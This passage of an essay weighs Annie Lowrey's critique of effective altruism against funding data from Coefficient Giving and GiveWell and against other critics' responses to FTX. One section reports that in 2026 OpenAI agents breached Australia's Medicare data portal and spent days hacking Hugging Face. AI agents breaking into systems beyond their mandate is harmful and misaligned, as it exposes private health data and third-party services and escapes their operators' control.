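The two estimates use different methods, so small differences between 2019 and 2025 don't mean much, but the gap between Coefficient Giving and the other donors is too big to dismiss. The shift toward catastrophic risk in the funding data came largely from Coefficient Giving. The other donors, who gave about as much in total, still put most of their money into global health.

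Moore also estimates that total funding grew from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, while the share for catastrophic risks rose from 20% to 30%, or from about $240 million to $600 million. Funding for everything else also grew, from about $960 million to $1.4 billion. GiveWell raised 49% more than the year before, but the amount it directed to charities rose by only 8%, to $427 million. It expects those grants to save about 86,000 lives.

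In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) puts AI safety on track for slightly more than $1 billion. The year's grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new AI alignment organization. That is the funder's largest AI safety grant and equals the Future Fund's entire giving. But the largest grant Coefficient Giving has ever announced is $276 million, shared with GiveWell, for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

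Concern about AI even helped speed up spending on global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) mainly cites future money expected from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and from other funders. It also argues for spending sooner because advanced AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity later. But the increase is a "one-off surge", and much of the expected money depends on volatile assets, so health funding could fall again.

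None of this fully answers Lowrey. A dollar spent on AI research can't also buy bed nets, however fast both budgets grow, and more than four million young children still die every year in low- and middle-income countries. The figures are evidence against the claim that EA as a whole abandoned the poor, but not evidence that the AI money was well spent, which depends on whether it buys those 4 in a million.

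### Harm from AI "many years from now"

Lowrey's essay places harm from AI "many years from now". OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after she published it, and by 2026 AI systems were already causing harm.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace"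 automated AI development.

The two breaches show that AI agents can already do damage their makers didn't intend, so Lowrey was wrong about the timing of at least some harm. They don't show that AI could kill everyone. Breaking into a website is far less serious, and people contained both incidents. The letter is evidence that many people who build these systems worry about the speed of development, though they may be mistaken.

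Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organization's early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient". He has an obvious interest in thinking so. But he was a skeptic for years, and in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he admits that colleagues who expected rapid progress had predicted it better than he had. Those colleagues deserve credit for their forecasts of AI's capabilities, but their forecasts of catastrophe remain untested.

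These events don't support longtermism either. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, its potential victims are already alive, and no one needs a theory about future generations to care about them. The case for preventing harm from AI can then rely more on the calculation with 8 billion people and less on the one with trillions. The short timeline also weakens Lowrey's contrast between present needs and remote dangers, since an AI catastrophe would kill a child who sleeps under a bed net in Congo along with everyone else.

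The Hugging Face breach offers a small test of what the grants bought. OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a safety group, to help analyze what its agents had done. Coefficient Giving had helped start Redwood and had given it $36 million the previous November. Berger says that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." He may well be right, and the expertise is useful after a breach. But GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a shipment of bed nets will prevent, and nobody has a comparable figure for Redwood.

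## Whether the method can be kept without the movement, and what other critics said

Lowrey argues that measured giving is older than EA. Before EA began, development economists were running randomized trials and advocates of cash transfers were acting on the results. In her view, the movement added insularity and bad priorities, so measured giving can go on without it.

Lowrey quotes EA's description of itself as "a research field and practical community", and she would keep the research and drop the community.

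### Where the method came from

In a randomized trial of bed nets, researchers draw lots to decide which villages get them. Because the two groups of villages otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in deaths almost certainly comes from the nets.

Lowrey's history is roughly right. Mexico tested cash payments to poor rural families this way in the late 1990s, and economists at MIT set up a research center for such trials, now called J-PAL, in 2003. Medicine deserves some credit too, since epidemiologists ran the big African bed net trials in the 1990s. GiveWell opened in 2007, two years before Giving What We Can and about four years before the name "effective altruism" existed. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) traces forerunners of EA back to the 1780s.

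But a donor needs to know more than a trial can establish. Someone with $5,000 to give wants to know whether vitamin A would save more lives than nets for the same money, whether a particular charity delivers its nets, and whether that charity could use another $5,000. Somebody has to answer these questions and keep the answers up to date. The philosopher Leif Wenar recalls that he began building a website in 1998 to show donors which charities save the most lives (Wenar 2024). GiveWell later turned the same idea into a lasting institution.

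The method could have come to depend on the movement even though it came first. Vaccines, for example, are much older than the World Health Organization, but many children would go without them if the organization closed.

### What the movement supplies

GiveWell, Lowrey's best example of the method, has long had close ties to Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell and Coefficient now have separate boards, staff and money, but Coefficient and Good Ventures have still helped to pay GiveWell's running costs, up to a cap of 20%. In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Dylan Matthews calls GiveWell an EA institution, "one of the early and still one of the best".

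Some people use the method without joining the movement. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told MIT Technology Review that EA appealed to donors as "an off-the-shelf methodology" for data-driven giving. Donors who came for that would presumably use it under another name. Future Perfect, Matthews's section of Vox, picks stories the way effective altruists pick causes, by asking how important, solvable and neglected a problem is, but most of its staff aren't effective altruists. Its distance from the movement didn't prevent it from accepting a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in August 2022.

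The movement's motivation may be harder to replace than its money. Two weeks after Lowrey's essay, Lewis-Kraus (2022) wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* that the idea that EA's institutions might die off while its ideals flourished elsewhere "misses the point". He thought the culture was the valuable part, because effective altruists, unlike most people, felt obliged to do something practical about other people's misery.

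A rough calculation suggests how much that could matter. Americans give about 2% of their income to charity, while members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10%. On a salary of $60,000, that is $1,200 a year against $6,000. If the community dissolved and a member with that salary kept following GiveWell's advice but gave only 2%, the charities it recommends would lose $4,800 a year. Replacing that money would take four new donors giving $1,200 each. Nobody knows how many members would cut their giving like this. Some have kept their pledges for over a decade and might not need a community to continue.

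Most very rich donors don't use the method. Matthews lists $100 million from David Geffen for a private school for the children of UCLA professors, $400 million from John Paulson to Harvard and $150 million from Stephen Schwarzman to Yale for a performing arts center. At $5,000 per life, the three gifts would have saved about 130,000 lives, if the charities could have used that much money at the same cost per life. Someone outside the movement could have shown these men the figures, but only if they wanted to, and in practice effective altruists have done much of the persuading.

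### Coefficient Giving as a test

Days after FTX failed, Moskovitz tweeted that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or "provided convenient rationalization" for it, and that either was bad (Fortune, 2022). On 18 November 2025, his and Tuna's grantmaker changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving. To an outsider, the change might look like the separation Lowrey had asked for.

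The organization's own explanation doesn't fit that reading well. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its mission "remains the same" and that it wanted to help more donors increase their impact. Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name* adds that its leaders wanted to make sense to readers "less steeped in our way of thinking", and that they would have kept the old name if they hadn't found one they liked. The old name had never mentioned effective altruism, so changing it couldn't remove the label.

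Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has pledged to donate but keeps his distance from effective altruism, looks rather like the donor Lowrey had in mind. But a donor can drop the label and still hold the priorities she objects to, so whether he fits depends on how much of his money goes to malaria and how much to AI.

The money is a better test than the names. GiveWell's staff had not expected Coefficient's support to continue past 2025, but Coefficient renewed it, partly because it had reassessed how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations were. In July 2026, Coefficient increased its support by $825 million, to $1 billion. The increase is nearly twice what GiveWell directed to charities in 2025.

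Lowrey got more of the kind of giving she wanted, but the method is still mostly tied to the movement despite Coefficient's new name. The same couple still supplies most of Coefficient's money, the same organization still divides it among causes, and AI safety will get about as much in 2026 as GiveWell's recommendations. If anything, the episode counts against her forecast, since a funder with deep roots in the movement did more for measured giving in one month than any breakaway group has. It also supports her worry about donors, since one couple's grantmaker can withdraw the money as quickly as it added it.

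### Ideas, donors or the man

Many other writers were trying to explain FTX in the same weeks, and they disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to EA.

David Z. Morris, whose CoinDesk column Lowrey quoted, blamed effective altruism's ideas. In *How Effective Altruism Power Brokers Helped Make Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), he also accused its leaders of covering for Bankman-Fried. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book, *Stealing the Future*, traces the fraud to a hubris about ends and means that EA had instilled. If he is right, Lowrey's case for keeping the method without the movement is weaker, because a donor who ranks charities by lives saved per dollar is also reasoning from ends. But choosing between charities doesn't require cheating anyone, and a donor can reason this way about gifts and still think theft is wrong.

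Matthews also blamed ideas, though not the ones Lowrey did. He blamed utilitarianism without limits, an immature culture, and the lack of separation between Bankman-Fried and his charities, whose staff copied him in when they pitched stories to a journalist. He did not blame longtermism, billionaires' money or, in most cases, earning to give. His evidence about the ideas is an account, unconfirmed at the time, of a choice Alameda's leaders faced in early summer 2022. They could let Alameda default and keep FTX, or use FTX customers' money and either save both companies or lose both. According to that account, they chose the gamble, as a believer in maximizing expected value might. But many traders with no such philosophy have done the same when their firm was about to fail, so the choice doesn't show what motivated Alameda's leaders.

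Matthews wanted EA to mature and copy the habits of older foundations, and he cited Open Philanthropy as the model. Coefficient Giving's search for more donors and a clearer public identity is closer to his remedy than to Lowrey's. In an EA Forum reply, *Reflections on Vox’s “How effective altruism let SBF happen”*, the philosopher Richard Chappell agreed that EA was immature but thought Matthews then took the argument in the wrong direction.

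Timothy Noah put more weight on EA's rich donors than on its philosophy. In The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, he argued that EA avoids whatever might offend billionaires, above all inequality and taxes. On the EA Forum he found five posts on economic inequality, 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on wild animal welfare. The count is thin evidence, and Noah conceded that other philanthropies avoid inequality too. He went further than Lowrey in that he would still ask whether a billionaire had paid his taxes, even if the billionaire spent his fortune on mosquito nets, which she would be happy to see. A second New Republic article argued that no one can make a billion dollars without doing harm.

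The philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein came closest to Lowrey's view. In a Guardian article that GISME also carries, they credited EA with real improvements in cash transfers and global health, but argued that its political culture "practically invites" capture by the rich. They noted that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to work on AI risk and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. This compares a whole cause with a single charity and omits the $300 million that Open Philanthropy announced for GiveWell's recommendations that year. Their remedy is stronger than Lowrey's. They looked favorably on proposals to give the people whom philanthropy affects some control over it, whereas Lowrey would give donors better information but leave the decision to them, so a billionaire who adopted her method could drop it a year later.

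Lewis-Kraus, who blamed EA's leaders for ignoring warnings, also had the best evidence for Lowrey's charge of neglect, at least against Bankman-Fried. In the summer of 2022, Bankman-Fried told him that bed nets had never been a priority and that money for tropical diseases should come from people who thought them important. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried said at a New York Times conference that he had been thinking a lot about bed nets and malaria.

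Peter Singer blamed Bankman-Fried rather than the ideas behind effective altruism. Singer (2022) argued in Project Syndicate that the end sometimes does justify the means. His example, in the full text that Common Dreams (2022) republished, is Booker T. Washington, who let white donors believe that the Tuskegee Institute taught Black students only trades, farming and domestic service, when some were also studying philosophy. Singer called Bankman-Fried's alleged deception "unnecessary and unjustified", because dishonesty is inherently risky and this deception endangered the causes it was meant to help. Lowrey thinks the movement needs replacing, while Singer, whose 1972 essay helped to inspire it, thinks one donor behaved foolishly and wrongly. His argument may not reassure people who fear that EA excuses fraud, because if the main objection to a fraud is the risk, that objection is much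 weaker when nobody would ever discover the fraud.

The Washington Post's editorial board made a similar argument nearly a year later, in October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial. It wrote that one allegedly fraudulent man did not discredit the whole movement, but it also called longtermism "an arid conception of giving that flatters the fascinations of its adherents". That is very close to Lowrey's charge of vanity and neglect, though the board did not share her advice to leave the movement. *Modest Credit Where Credit Is Due File* (2023), a post on the blog Eschaton, quotes the passage and criticizes the board for being too kind. It objects that a billion people living forever and ten people living forever both add up to infinity, so longtermists can't rank one future above another. The objection applies to anyone who counts an endless future, but most longtermist estimates assume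 a very large finite number of people.

None of these writers answers Lowrey by name, and no reply from EA's leaders is known. Nothing suggests that her essay influenced Coefficient Giving.

### Critics who would drop the method too

Critics had made several of Lowrey's points in print before the collapse of FTX gave her a vivid example. In 2021 the philosopher Alice Crary complained in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that EA had "mostly gotten a pass", because many critics saw little harm in persuading bankers and tech entrepreneurs to give. MIT Technology Review's complaint about the far future also came before the collapse.

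Other critics object to the method Lowrey wants to keep. In 2013, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism* attacked EA's approach as "moralistic, hyper-rationalistic, top-down". In *Debate about Effective Altruism*, Crary (2024) said that EA should be abandoned, partly because of the evidence it relies on. She argues that effective altruists present their reliance on randomized trials and the metrics of welfare economics as common sense, when it is a highly technical program. That program favors cheap interventions with measurable benefits.

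This is a serious problem for anyone who wants large political changes, including Lowrey. Trials can show what a monthly payment does for a household in Kenya, but not whether a national basic income is worth the taxes needed to pay for it, because researchers can't randomly assign countries to adopt one. A donor who funded only what trials support might never fund a campaign for basic income, the policy in Lowrey's book.

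People can also die or fall ill while donors wait for evidence. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her organization identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019, then acted slowly, partly because it was waiting for more data. Lead damages children's brains permanently, and she regrets the delay. She concludes that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, not that donors should ignore data.

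Wenar gave up on the kind of ranking he had once hoped to publish. He thinks EA's philosophers and billionaires captured each other, and that charity evaluators advertise the good that aid does while saying too little about the harm. Trials answer part of the second objection. If a program kills some children and saves others in the same villages, a count of deaths reflects both. But the count misses harm done elsewhere, such as when a well-funded charity hires nurses away from clinics in the next district. Evaluators can look for such effects and subtract them, but that again requires judgment, which Lowrey's donor would have to trust.
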